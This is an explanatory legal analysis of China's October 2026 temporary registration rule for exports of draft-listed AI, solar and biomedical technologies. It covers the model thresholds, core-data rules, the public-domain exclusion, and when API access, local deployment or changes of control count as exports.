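# China's Temporary Registration Rule for AI Technology Exports, in Force Since October 16, 2026

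## What China announced on October 16, 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published Announcement No. 48, proposing to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in artificial intelligence (AI), to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The Catalogue, which dates from 2001, lists technologies that companies in China may not export or may export only with a licence. The ministries also required exporters, starting that day, to register any export of the 40 technologies with MOFCOM before it takes place, while the proposed additions were still in draft.

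The Chinese text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), combines two measures of different legal status. The draft additions to the Catalogue, the 40 technologies in Annex 1, had no binding force as list entries. From October 16 to November 15, 2026, the ministries accepted public comments by email, fax or letter on the range of technologies, the technical thresholds, the controls and the planned simplifications. They did not list the second measure, temporary registration, among the subjects for comment. It took effect on publication and lasts until the revised Catalogue formally enters into force. It also covers exports that had begun before October 16 and were not yet complete.

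During this interval, exporters have to report deals in technologies that the draft itself neither bans nor subjects to licensing. This also applies to technologies the ministries intend to prohibit outright.

The ministries would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of another 26, according to MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), its spokesperson's answers to reporters. Of these 40 technologies, 23 belong to AI (large models, software agents, computing clusters and information processing), 12 to solar power and 5 to biomedicine, and each field has technologies in both groups. In AI, the ministries would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. In solar power, they would ban the export of production technology for perovskite and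 tandem modules, and require a licence to export the engineering technology for polysilicon lines that produce 30,000 tonnes a year or more.

### The Catalogue and its three classes

Technology may leave China freely unless a law or regulation provides otherwise, and the Catalogue lists exceptions. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control centre, explains in a translator's note to its *《中国輸出禁止･輸出制限技術リスト》の調整、公布に関する公告* (2021) that the rules behind the Catalogue came out of the opening of technology trade that accompanied China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

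Those rules are the State Council's Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export (*中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例*, 2020). Under Article 2, a technology export is any transfer of technology from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This includes selling or licensing a patent, transferring a trade secret and providing a technical service.

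Every technology falls into one of three classes. Nobody may export a prohibited technology. A restricted technology needs an export licence, and under the Regulations the contract takes effect only once MOFCOM issues it. Exporters may freely export any technology not in the Catalogue, but they must register the contract. MOFCOM described these classes in July 2025, in answers that appear in English in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025).

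It is hard to predict from the Catalogue whether a sensitive technology will be banned or merely licensed. The Catalogue opens with "reference principles" for each group. The four grounds for prohibition, which include national security, public morality and the protection of health, are also the four grounds for restriction, in almost the same words. Both lists appear in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The choice is left to the ministries' judgment, as the two AI examples above suggest. The draft puts software that writes malicious code and software that finds vulnerabilities in different classes, although the two are closely related.

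If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, 14 technologies will become prohibited and 26 restricted. Until then, they count as unlisted unless an existing Catalogue entry covers them. Temporary registration is required in addition to the existing rules.

### The legal basis

The ministries based the announcement on the Regulations and on the Foreign Trade Law, which ranks above them. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, revised that law on December 27, 2025, and the revised version, *中华人民共和国对外贸易法* (2025), has applied since March 1, 2026. MOFCOM's spokesperson cited Article 20 as the basis for revising the Catalogue and Articles 18 and 20 as the basis for temporary registration, but did not identify which clause imposes the duty to register.

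Article 18 of the Foreign Trade Law says the state may prohibit or restrict the import or export of goods or technologies, "or take other necessary measures", on any of twelve grounds, according to the translation that accompanies National Law Review's *China’s National People’s Congress Releases Foreign Trade Law With IP Chapter* (2025). The first ground is national security, the public interest or public morality, and the twelfth is any other circumstance in which such a step is necessary.

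Article 20 has two paragraphs. The first, which is the authority for the Catalogue, has MOFCOM, together with other departments, draw up, adjust and publish the lists of prohibited and restricted goods and technologies. The second allows MOFCOM, with the approval of the State Council (China's cabinet), to temporarily prohibit or restrict particular goods or technologies that are not on the lists.

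Much of this carries over from the earlier law. Wei's side-by-side comparison of the two texts, *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (2025), shows that Article 20 continues the former Article 17 with little change. Article 18 differs more from its predecessor, Article 15, which provided only for restricting or prohibiting trade and had no twelfth ground. The law firm Covington's *China Amends Foreign Trade Law to Expand Countermeasure Toolkit* (2026) describes the new phrase about other measures as a catch-all. Geopolitechs' *Strengthening Legal Toolkit for International Economic Confrontation* goes further, interpreting the phrase as authority for conditional measures and "supporting regulatory actions".

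Temporary registration probably rests on the phrase "necessary measures" in Article 18. A duty to register is not a ban, and it is hard to call it a restriction under the law, since Article 21 has the state manage restricted technologies through licences. The other possible legal basis is the temporary power in Article 20. The ministries wrote that they were acting "upon approval" (经批准), which is consistent with the State Council approval this power requires, but they did not name the approving body, and the power covers only prohibitions and restrictions. The legal basis matters because Article 73 provides penalties for failing to carry out "necessary measures" under Article 18.

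The Regulations contribute less, because they contain the licensing procedure and the ordinary registration of contracts but no rule on registering exports of technologies that are only being considered for the Catalogue. They are also out of date. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export (2020)* lists the 2020 version as valid, and that version still cites Article 16 of the Foreign Trade Law for the grounds for prohibition and restriction. Those grounds are now in Article 18, and Article 16 contains the general rule that trade is free.

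### Why this is not the Export Control Law

In Chinese law, "export control" is a term from a separate statute, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国出口管制法* (2020), or Export Control Law. English-language coverage uses the term in its everyday sense, which is fair but blurs the legal distinction. Both Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) use it in their headlines.

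The Export Control Law covers military and nuclear items, dual-use items, and other goods, technologies and services that bear on national security or on duties such as non-proliferation. Dual-use items have civilian uses but also have military uses or help to increase military potential, especially for weapons of mass destruction. The government administers the law through separate control lists and licences. The Regulations cover technology that moves from inside China to outside it, while the Export Control Law also applies when Chinese citizens or organisations supply controlled items to foreign organisations or individuals.

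The Catalogue is not one of that law's control lists, as CISTEC points out. When the ministries revised it in 2020, they said that dual-use technologies would fall under the export control system, and both the Regulations (Article 42) and the Foreign Trade Law (Article 80) leave such items to separate legislation. Still, CSET counts the Catalogue and the two dual-use lists as the three main documents for understanding what China controls, and the law firm Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026) treats technology export and export control as parallel obligations for Chinese companies investing abroad. A developer whose AI system has a plausible military use should check both regimes, since nothing in Announcement No. 48 suggests that registering under one satisfies the other.

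### Two other registrations with similar names

Chinese companies already register technology contracts in two ways, and it is easy to mistake either for the new duty.

The closest procedure is the contract registration that applies to every unlisted technology. After signing a contract, the exporter sends MOFCOM or its local counterpart an application form, a copy of the contract and proof of the parties' legal status. Under the State Council's Regulations, the authority has three working days to register the contract and issue a certificate, which the exporter uses to deal with banks, customs, and the tax and foreign exchange authorities. The contract is valid once the parties lawfully conclude it, even if it is not registered.

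Temporary registration applies only to the draft additions and must come before the export. MOFCOM asks for details of the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. The requirement also applies when there is no ordinary technology contract, for instance when a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of a technology in China. The ministries did not say that temporary registration replaces contract registration. Since the draft additions are still unlisted technologies, an exporter who licenses one abroad would seem to need both.

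The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the other procedure, which certifies contracts for developing, transferring or licensing technology, and for related consulting and services. Its rules happened to change on March 1, 2026, the same day the revised Foreign Trade Law took effect. China Briefing's *China Technology Contract Registration* (2026) explains that this registration is voluntary and that companies want it for the tax relief. With a certified contract, a qualifying company can avoid value-added tax. It can also pay no corporate income tax on the first 5 million yuan of its yearly income from technology transfers, and half the usual rate on the rest. The certificate does not affect whether the technology may be exported.

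### MOFCOM's reasons

MOFCOM's spokesperson presented the revision as routine. The ministries have adjusted the Catalogue several times since 2001, adding and removing technologies. The spokesperson said the revision does not target any particular country, region or entity, and that the ministries acted now because AI, biomedical and solar technologies are increasingly used in sensitive fields. The spokesperson added that other major economies also impose controls, and that China wants to prevent technology from spreading improperly or escaping control while still allowing normal exchange.

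The spokesperson's main example of AI risk was automated malicious code, which attackers could use against critical infrastructure, the defence industry or government systems, and which would be dangerous in the hands of non-state groups. The stated aim is to keep AI under human control. The spokesperson also promised that most AI technology would remain free to export and that simplified licences would cover several common cases, such as releasing technology as open source.

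The security argument is convincing for malicious code but weaker for the polysilicon item, where the threshold is a production volume that has no obvious connection with military use. Commercial advantage is a likely second motive. CSET's translators took China's addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign of its confidence that it leads the world in them, and the solar items can be read the same way. The spokesperson's promise to remove technologies from the Catalogue once they are no longer advanced also fits that reading. The claim of neutrality between countries needs a small qualification too, because the spokesperson offered "more convenience and support" for technology exports that serve cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

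MOFCOM gave three purposes for registering exports before the list is final: to learn what demand there is for exporting these technologies, to manage them better, and to guard against potential export risks. Gathering information is clearly a large part of it, since officials who are still settling the thresholds can see which deals a given threshold would affect. The mention of risk suggests that MOFCOM also wants to watch for a rush of sales, including among deals already under way. A public consultation on a ban gives the owner of a technology a reason to sell it before the ban takes effect. MOFCOM has not stated this motive, though it fits the decision to include unfinished exports.

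It is unclear whether any earlier draft of the Catalogue came with a similar duty. The spokesperson called the revision routine but cited no precedent for the registration. Geopolitechs mentions a public consultation but no registration in its summary of the January 2, 2025 draft, which dealt mainly with battery materials, lithium and gallium, but the summary is brief and may have left it out. Any earlier duty must have had a different legal basis, because the general power to take "other necessary measures" entered the Foreign Trade Law only on March 1, 2026.

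## Is the technology on the draft list?

An exporter must register only if its technology matches one of the 40 entries in Annex 1 of Announcement No. 48, and MOFCOM leaves the exporter to decide whether it does. *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reproduces in full the answers in which the ministry's spokesperson set out this rule. Companies that have difficulty may consult either ministry, but the announcement has no procedure for getting a binding ruling.

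Annex 1 is a Chinese-language file attached to the announcement, and 华尔街见闻 reproduces it as images. English-language accounts describe only some of its entries. *Beijing's Turn* (2026), published by the small explainer site Token Runner and based on the Chinese text, gives the codes and limits of several AI entries. Each code ends in J if the ministries propose to prohibit the technology (*jinzhi*) or X if they propose to restrict it (*xianzhi*).

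Most entries include a specific technical limit, according to the spokesperson, and technology that falls short of it is not on the list. The controls also don't cover products made with a listed technology, so a company can sell finished AI chips abroad without falling under these controls, even if the technology for designing them is listed. Solar power is an exception, since MOFCOM also controls key equipment that embodies a listed solar technology. The announcement has no such clause for AI.

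Exporters need to check the Catalogue as well as the draft, because a technology may already be listed there and need a licence today. For example, the ministries added personalised recommendation based on data analysis to the restricted list in August 2020, where it remains. They did so while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Exporters can use CSET's translation of the full Catalogue, as revised in July 2025.

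### The AI entries

Annex 1 includes chip design, but it is not among the four AI groups named in the announcement, so a chip design company that read only the announcement could wrongly conclude that the draft does not affect it. The table shows the main AI entries whose terms are known from the spokesperson, the press and Token Runner. A company whose technology is not in the table still has to check the rest of the annex.

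| Technology | Proposed class | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's core data and then offered as a service (266501J) | Prohibited | Use of core data in training |
| Largest and leading large models (266504X) | Restricted | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-10 place |
| Agents for highly sensitive settings | Prohibited | Specially or mainly for such settings, and high-performing |
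| Advanced agents (266505X) | Restricted | 20-step task decomposition, 60 agents at once, 200 tools |
| AI chip design and advanced packaging (266506X) | Restricted | 14 nanometres or below for chip design |
| Technology of large computing clusters (266507X) | Restricted | More than 10,000 accelerator cards |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | No figure given by the spokesperson |
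| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted | No figure given by the spokesperson |

An agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, calling on other software as needed. The restricted entry covers agents that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at the same time and use at least 200 tools. Token Runner lists these three figures without the "or" it puts between the limits for large models, which suggests that an agent must reach all three. This matters because many ordinary products could reach one of them. A customer can connect more tools to an agent after buying it, and the number of agents that run at once depends partly on how much computing power the customer pays for. An exporter would do well to measure what the system can do as designed, since its default settings are easy to change.

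The ban on agents is narrower than some of the press coverage implies. Global Times describes it as covering agents that serve key information infrastructure, national defence and core government affairs. The Chinese wording given by 华尔街见闻 adds that the agent must be specially or mainly for such highly sensitive settings and must reach a high level of performance. The ban would therefore not cover a general office agent that a government department buys, and it might not cover a simple agent built for a power grid.

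In chip design, the 14-nanometre limit refers to a generation of manufacturing process, and newer generations have smaller numbers. The leading AI chips use processes of 5 nanometres or below, so the limit covers the design of almost any AI chip that could compete with them. Global Times also mentions design technology for 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips, which have several pieces of silicon set side by side on a shared base or stacked. The Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) adds that the proposed restrictions include design technology for some memory chips.

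The cluster entry concerns the technology behind installations of more than 10,000 accelerator cards, the processors that do the heavy calculation in AI training. The spokesperson distinguished technologies from products, so the entry does not cover the cards themselves. It presumably covers the knowledge of how to connect so many processors, divide the work among them and keep a training run going when some fail.

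The two cybersecurity entries seem to belong to the information-processing group, and they are harder to separate than their different classes suggest. "Mutation" here means rewriting malicious code so that security software no longer recognises it. A company may sell an automated testing service that finds a flaw and then writes code to prove that an attacker could use it. Finding the flaw looks like the restricted technology, while writing the code may come close to the prohibited one, depending on how the ministries define malicious code. General-purpose coding models can also do some of both, and the spokesperson did not explain whether such a model falls under either entry or only under the one for large models.

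### The three tests for large models

The entry that matters for most AI developers is 266504X, which would restrict the export of the largest and most capable models. It includes their weights (the numerical parameters a model acquires in training), key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, and know-how about the architecture and its optimisation. A developer that keeps its weights in China but sells the training code to a foreign partner may therefore be exporting technology under this entry.

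A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability is at a "globally leading level" (达到全球领先水平), which means a place in the global top ten at the time of export on public evaluations, call volume or similar measures.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department used the same compute limit in a rule, since withdrawn, that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models. The Chinese draft adds two other ways for a model to qualify, which matter because many large models use far less computation than their size suggests.

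Developers commonly estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design that sends each token through only a small part of the network, so only the parameters in that part, called active parameters, count.

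For example, a developer might train a model with 2 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for any one token, on 30 trillion tokens. The training would take an estimated 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴, operations, which is about an eleventh of the 10²⁶ limit. The developer would need roughly 333 trillion tokens to reach the limit with the same design. The entry still covers the model because it has 2 trillion parameters.

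If the same model had 1.5 trillion parameters in total, with 50 billion still active, it would fail both numerical tests and could qualify only through its ranking. An exporter who mistakenly put the total into the formula instead of the active number would get 2.7 × 10²⁶ and might register unnecessarily. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token would need about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train on the same 30 trillion tokens. It would meet the compute test with less than a third of the parameters that the size test requires.

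The formula omits reinforcement learning, which usually follows the main training run and in which the model generates answers and learns from scores on them. It also omits the computation developers may use to produce synthetic training data or on runs that they abandon. These omissions are unlikely to matter for the illustrative model, which has an elevenfold margin, but a developer whose estimate comes to 8 × 10²⁵ would need to ask the ministries what they count.

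The size test probably refers to total parameters. If it referred to active parameters, a model at the limit would pass 10²⁶ operations after only about 8.3 trillion tokens, far fewer than in the example above. Nearly every model that met the size test would then also meet the compute test, and the ministries would have had little reason to include both.

The ministries named no models, but some above the threshold are easy to identify. Chan reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. In September, the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) described Kimi K3 as the open-weight model with the most parameters in the world (*大模型练好“通用能力”学深“专业课”走进千行百业*). The ministries consulted major companies before publishing the draft, so they presumably knew which models exceeded the threshold.

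At least one developer, MiniMax, has treated the annex as covering some of its models. It told the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had completed the registration for them, Token Runner reports. The report does not specify which test those models met, and the company may have registered as a precaution.

### Models trained on core data or important data

The ban on models trained on core data depends instead on the training data and on whether the developer then offers the model as a service. The wording that Token Runner quotes refers to a "large model" but sets no threshold for size, compute or ranking, so even a relatively small one could fall under the ban.

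The Chinese term in this entry, 核心数据 (core data), is a legal category, though English-language reports use vaguer phrases such as "sensitive national data" (Chan) and "national key sensitive data" (Global Times). The Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the national economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. Text that anyone can read on the internet is unlikely to qualify. Developers that train models for ministries, defence companies or operators of critical infrastructure on those clients' internal records have the most reason to worry. They also have fewer options than other developers, because the spokesperson mentioned only restricted models when describing the exemption for access through an API (a programming interface to a model that stays on the developer's servers).

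Important data is the category below core data. In Chinese data law, it means data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. The draft sets an allowance of 0.1% for important data, which spares a developer whose training set contains only traces of it. The spokesperson did not mention the allowance in their answers.

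A share of 0.1% can be a lot of material. In a training set of 30 trillion tokens, it is 30 billion tokens, the equivalent of several hundred thousand books. The share also depends on the unit, since a video collection may be a small share of a training set's files but a large share of its bytes. An exporter that relies on the allowance should record which unit it used and how it arrived at the figure.

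The harder task is recognising important data in the first place, because the definition is abstract and the details differ by industry. Some local authorities have published lists for companies that want to send data abroad. One is 北京市政府's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025), issued by the Beijing city government for its free-trade and service-industry pilot zones. For the car industry, its examples of important data include:

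- street footage, location data and traffic flows that reveal military zones, defence research units or Party and government offices at county level and above
- traffic and logistics data that reflect how the economy is doing
- data on the operation of a region's vehicle-charging network, such as the location, use and billing of charging points
- video from outside the vehicle that shows faces or number plates

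The city wrote the list to regulate data exports, and the list does not bind anyone classifying a model under Announcement No. 48. It still gives a good idea of what Chinese officials consider important data. If a company trains a driving model on video from its customers' cars, important data would probably make up far more than 0.1% of the total, while a developer of a general chatbot might have very little.

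The Beijing list also includes data that could reveal sensitive information when combined and analysed. This is awkward for AI developers because training combines huge amounts of data. For example, a few hundred million delivery records could show how supplies reach a naval base, even if each record is harmless. A developer that checks its sources one at a time could therefore miss important data that exist only in the combined set.

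### Rankings, updates and modified models

Of the three tests for large models, the one for a globally leading level is the hardest to apply. The developer knows the model's compute and size, which are fixed once training ends, but whether the model ranks in the top ten depends on who does the ranking and what competitors have released since.

Token Runner translates the annex's standard as "mainstream public evaluations" and gives no list of approved ones. Developers can choose from many, including mathematics and programming tests and sites where users vote for the better of two answers. A model may rank seventh in programming and thirtieth in general knowledge. On a literal reading, a top-ten place in one mainstream ranking could be enough, which would bring in far more than ten models. A stricter reading would require a high overall rank, but then someone would have to decide how to combine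 the rankings. It is also unclear whether several versions of a model take up one place or several.

Call volume, or how much developers use a model, reflects popularity and price as much as capability. The best-known public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. CCTV reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, reached the top of a global developer ranking in 2026, and that Chinese models ranked first in the world by call volume in OpenRouter's data for many weeks in a row.

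*公司计划开发AI智能体，选哪款国产大模型更合适？* (数码问答课, 2026), a Chinese column labeled as AI-generated, gives more recent figures, which are therefore only indicative. For November 2–8, it ranks a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first on OpenRouter with 56 trillion tokens and the older version second with 17.6 trillion. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash is third with 13.2 trillion, and Tencent's Hunyuan Hy4, new to the list, is fourth with 12.8 trillion. The column recommends the DeepSeek model to companies that make many calls and watch their costs.

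If these figures are roughly right, the test could catch models that are popular because they are cheap, whether or not they come near 2 trillion parameters or 10²⁶ operations. A model's status could also change quickly. If the test ranks models by call volume, Hunyuan Hy4 would have risen from outside the top ten to fourth place within a week.

The ministries apply the test at the time of export. If a model has dropped to fifteenth place by the time its developer transfers the weights, its earlier rank does not count. The test is harder to apply to exports that take months. Suppose a developer licenses a twelfth-ranked model to a foreign company and promises regular updates, and the model rises to ninth before the second update. Since the duty to register extends to unfinished exports, the cautious reading is that the developer must register before sending that update.

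A new model has no public ranking or call volume on the day its developer first exports it. Read literally, the test would therefore miss a model that everyone expects to be among the best in the world. The ministries may not accept that reading from a developer whose own launch material compares the model favourably with the current top ten. While this is uncertain, registering is safer.

Modified versions are also difficult to classify. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, normally leaves the number of parameters almost unchanged. A fine-tuned version of a model with 2 trillion parameters therefore still meets the size test, however little work went into it. The compute test is less clear. A company may use very little compute to fine-tune a model that another developer trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The exported weights are the product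 of both rounds of training, so it makes more sense to add the two figures than to count only the company's own.

The effect of compressing a model depends on the method. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer digits, which shrinks the file but not the number of parameters, so the model still meets the size test. Pruning removes parameters and may take a model below the limit. Distillation trains a new, smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. On the face of it, the smaller model has its own size and training compute, though one can argue that the work done by the larger model should count too.

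The spokesperson placed "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices outside the controls on large models, which suggests the ministries are not much concerned about small versions for phones and laptops. The methods for producing them may still be controlled, because the entry includes know-how about optimisation. For example, the entry may cover a team's technique for shrinking a 2-trillion-parameter model without losing much of its ability, even if it does not cover the resulting small model.

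### Technology that is already public

Even if an AI technology meets one of the limits, the announcement excludes it if it has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. This exclusion appears in the passage on AI, so it may not apply to biomedicine or solar power. For biomedicine, the announcement instead offers simplified, "automatic" licences when a company licenses its technology abroad without transferring ownership. It mentions no relief for solar power. The spokesperson described the exclusion slightly more cautiously, as something the ministries plan to do.

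Technology should qualify for the "public domain" exclusion if it is available to the public, even if it is still under copyright. Developers who publish open weights usually keep the copyright and attach a licence, sometimes with conditions on commercial use. The exclusion applies to a lot of technology, since Chinese open-source AI models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide by September 2026, according to CCTV.

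The exclusion changes how the size test applies to Kimi K3. The model has more than 2 trillion parameters, but Moonshot had already published its weights when the ministries issued the draft, so anyone may pass them on without registering. Any training code, intermediate checkpoints or optimisation notes that the company has not published remain subject to the entry. If a research paper explains the idea behind a training method but omits the settings that make it work, the exclusion covers only the idea.

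For this reason, an exporter should compare exactly what it plans to transfer with what is public. For example, a company in China might fine-tune Kimi K3 on a foreign bank's documents and deliver the new weights to the bank. Although the original weights are public, the fine-tuned ones have never been published, and the model still has more than 2 trillion parameters. The entry covers weights, and the announcement makes no exception for modified versions of public models, so the company would be wise to register, even though one could argue that it is exporting only the small difference between the two versions.

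Because of the word "already", a developer also can't avoid the rule by publishing a technology and then calling it public. The first publication of new weights can be an export that needs registration. MiniMax evidently took this view, since its registration included the open-source release of some of its models.

Selling a patent to a foreign buyer probably still requires registration if the technology is on the draft list, even though patent offices publish the inventions they protect and public technology is exempt. The ministries list the transfer of intellectual property among the exports that exporters must register, and that rule would have little effect on AI patents if publication by a patent office were enough to exempt them. Anyone can probably read and discuss the information in the patent abroad without registering.

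## Does the transaction have to be registered?

A company that exports a technology on the draft list has to register the deal if it falls into one of four situations. MOFCOM and MOST set them out in Announcement No. 48:

- The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling the intellectual property.
- It authorises the use abroad of technology that is in China, for instance by licensing the intellectual property.
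- The owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign entity.
- MOFCOM explicitly requires registration in some other case, by notice or similar means.

Most ordinary deals are sales or licences. Neither situation depends on payment, so a free licence counts too. The Chinese wording on licences (境内技术授权境外使用) specifies where the technology will be used but not who will use it. A licence to a Chinese company's office in Singapore therefore seems to count, while a licence to a foreign company that will use the technology only inside China seems not to.

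A change of control is different because the technology may never leave the country. The servers and engineers can stay in Hangzhou while a foreign company buys the business that owns the code. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) summarizes comments by Ting Peng, a trade-compliance partner at the law firm BZW, who stressed that the duty extends beyond traditional technology transfers. Peng said it could affect cross-border investments, intellectual property transactions and corporate deals, especially in biopharmaceuticals.

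Under the last situation, MOFCOM can widen the duty to register without reissuing the announcement. Its spokesperson has already said that exporters of the key solar equipment in the draft must always register, although selling a machine is not obviously a sale or licence of technology. AI companies should watch for similar notices in their field.

### Exports begun before October 16

The ministries published the announcement at about 4 p.m. on a Friday, and the duty to register took effect immediately. It applies even to exports already in progress, as Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics emphasised. The announcement does not define when an export begins or ends, and it sets no separate deadline for deals under way.

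Some cases are easy. If a developer signed a licence in September and planned to deliver the weights on October 20, the export was unfinished when the rule took effect on October 16, so the developer had to register it before delivery. If the developer delivered everything on October 10 and the customer is still paying in instalments, the export is probably complete, because only payment remains.

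Long licences are harder to assess. Suppose a developer delivered a model in August under a licence that runs until 2029. It makes more sense to treat the export as complete once the developer has handed over everything it promised, though one could argue that the export lasts as long as the licence. That reading would bring in years of old contracts, and it fits badly with a duty to register *before* exporting, since the developer can no longer do that for a model it has already sent. If the developer still owes the customer new versions, training code or help from its engineers, it should register before the next delivery.

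The same reasoning applies to company takeovers. If an investor signed an agreement in September to buy a Chinese AI company and the purchase is due to close in December, the parties would still need to register because control has not yet passed.

### MOFCOM's line between transfer and access

Many Chinese AI companies run their models themselves and charge foreign customers for the answers, without giving them the technology. When a reporter asked which kinds of overseas business the controls would cover, MOFCOM's spokesperson said the main test is whether restricted technology moves out of China.

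Local deployment, which means installing a restricted model on computers abroad, counts as a technology export. The spokesperson listed several ways of serving foreign users that do not:

- API calls
- apps and websites
- software as a service, which customers use online while the provider runs it
- lightweight deployment on a user's own device

Most of this follows from the test, because the customer receives only the model's output. Lightweight deployment is an exception. A phone must store a model's weights to run it offline, so some technology leaves China, though a model that small will usually fall far below the draft's limits. The spokesperson did not give a maximum size or say whether a powerful workstation counts as a user's device.

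The line suits companies that want to sell abroad while keeping their research at home. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a managing director at the consultancy Ankura in Beijing, told Reuters that the government seems to prefer this arrangement.

Other governments can control different transactions. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to some advanced AI models and treated remote access through an API as a controlled "release", according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

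### Does the line already apply?

The reporter's question was about the period after the revised Catalogue takes effect. In a separate answer on temporary registration, the spokesperson covered the four situations but did not mention APIs or software as a service, and the announcement does not mention them either. A Reuters story, published by AsiaOne as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), describes the exemption for online access as part of the proposed controls and reports the duty to register separately.

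On a strict reading, API access might therefore need registration for now. A foreign customer accepts terms of service that allow it to use the model, which looks a little like authorising the use abroad of technology located in China. MOFCOM also wants to learn how much demand there is for these technologies, and it would learn a lot from API sales.

API access is probably already exempt. The duty to register applies to technology exports, which under the Regulations involve a transfer out of China, whereas an API customer receives a service and the technology stays where it was. A temporary measure meant to prepare for the new Catalogue is also unlikely to cover more kinds of business than the Catalogue itself.

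Companies' actions so far are consistent with this, though they are weak evidence. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registrations in October for open-source release and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, and the state-affiliated account that announced the registrations did not present them as permission to keep serving those users.

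The lawyers' comments do not settle the question. Peng's are about investments and corporate deals. The law firm Han Kun wrote about AI exports in *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026), but that was in April, six months before the draft. It said regulators look beyond changes of ownership to whether technology leaves China in substance (实质性出境). That approach favours an ordinary API provider, whose technology stays in China. It would not protect a company that signs an API contract but also sends the customer checkpoints.

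### Five common cases

These cases assume that the technology is on the draft list and that nobody has yet made it public.

**A foreign customer calls an API.** A hospital in Jakarta sends questions to a restricted model on servers in China and gets answers back. The developer probably does not need to register, however many calls the hospital makes. The answer changes if the developer fine-tunes the model for the hospital and lets it download the new weights. It may also change if the developer's engineers teach the hospital's staff how to train or optimise such a model, because the Regulations treat technical services as a form of technology export. If the hospital used the answers to train a smaller model of its own, some of the original model's ability would end up abroad, but the developer would not have handed over any weights or code.

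**A developer installs a model in a foreign bank's data centre.** The bank may want this to keep its customers' records on its own systems. This is the clearest case for registration because it involves both local deployment and a licence to use the model abroad. The developer should register before sending the weights.

Encrypting the weights so that the bank cannot inspect them would not obviously help, because the announcement makes no exception for encrypted technology. The developer could instead sell the bank a sealed server containing the model and argue that the server is a product, since the controls do not cover products made with a listed technology. That argument is weak for a large model, because its weights are part of the listed technology.

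**A Chinese company uses its own cloud abroad.** A company might put servers in Frankfurt to answer European customers faster. The customers' API calls are not exports, but the company first has to copy the model weights to Frankfurt. MOFCOM's spokesperson treated deployment on a company's own overseas cloud as an export, though one that may qualify for an automatic licence after adoption.

It is less clear which of the four situations applies today, because ownership stays the same and a company does not normally license a model to itself. If a foreign subsidiary runs the servers, the parent is authorising it to use the model abroad. Even without a subsidiary, the wording on licences may be broad enough to cover the copying, since it concerns where the model is used. The company would be wise to register before copying the weights.

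Researchers at major Chinese AI labs have also been asking for guidance on whether the rules cover training or running models on rented servers that foreign companies own abroad, EconoTimes reports, citing Reuters. The rules probably do cover running a model on them, because if a company's own servers count, servers under someone else's control should too.

A lab that trains a model on a rented cluster in Malaysia has to send its training code there, and the entry for large models includes source code. If it starts from a model it trained in China, it also has to send that model's weights. If it trains a new model from scratch, the finished weights are created in Malaysia and have never been in China. Supplying them to a customer in Thailand would then not move them out of China, although the lab would still have exported the code.

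**A parent company shares code with a foreign subsidiary.** If a parent company lets an engineer at its London subsidiary use its model-training code there, that probably counts as authorising use abroad, even without a written licence. The subsidiary is a separate legal entity outside China, and the announcement has no exemption for transfers within a corporate group.

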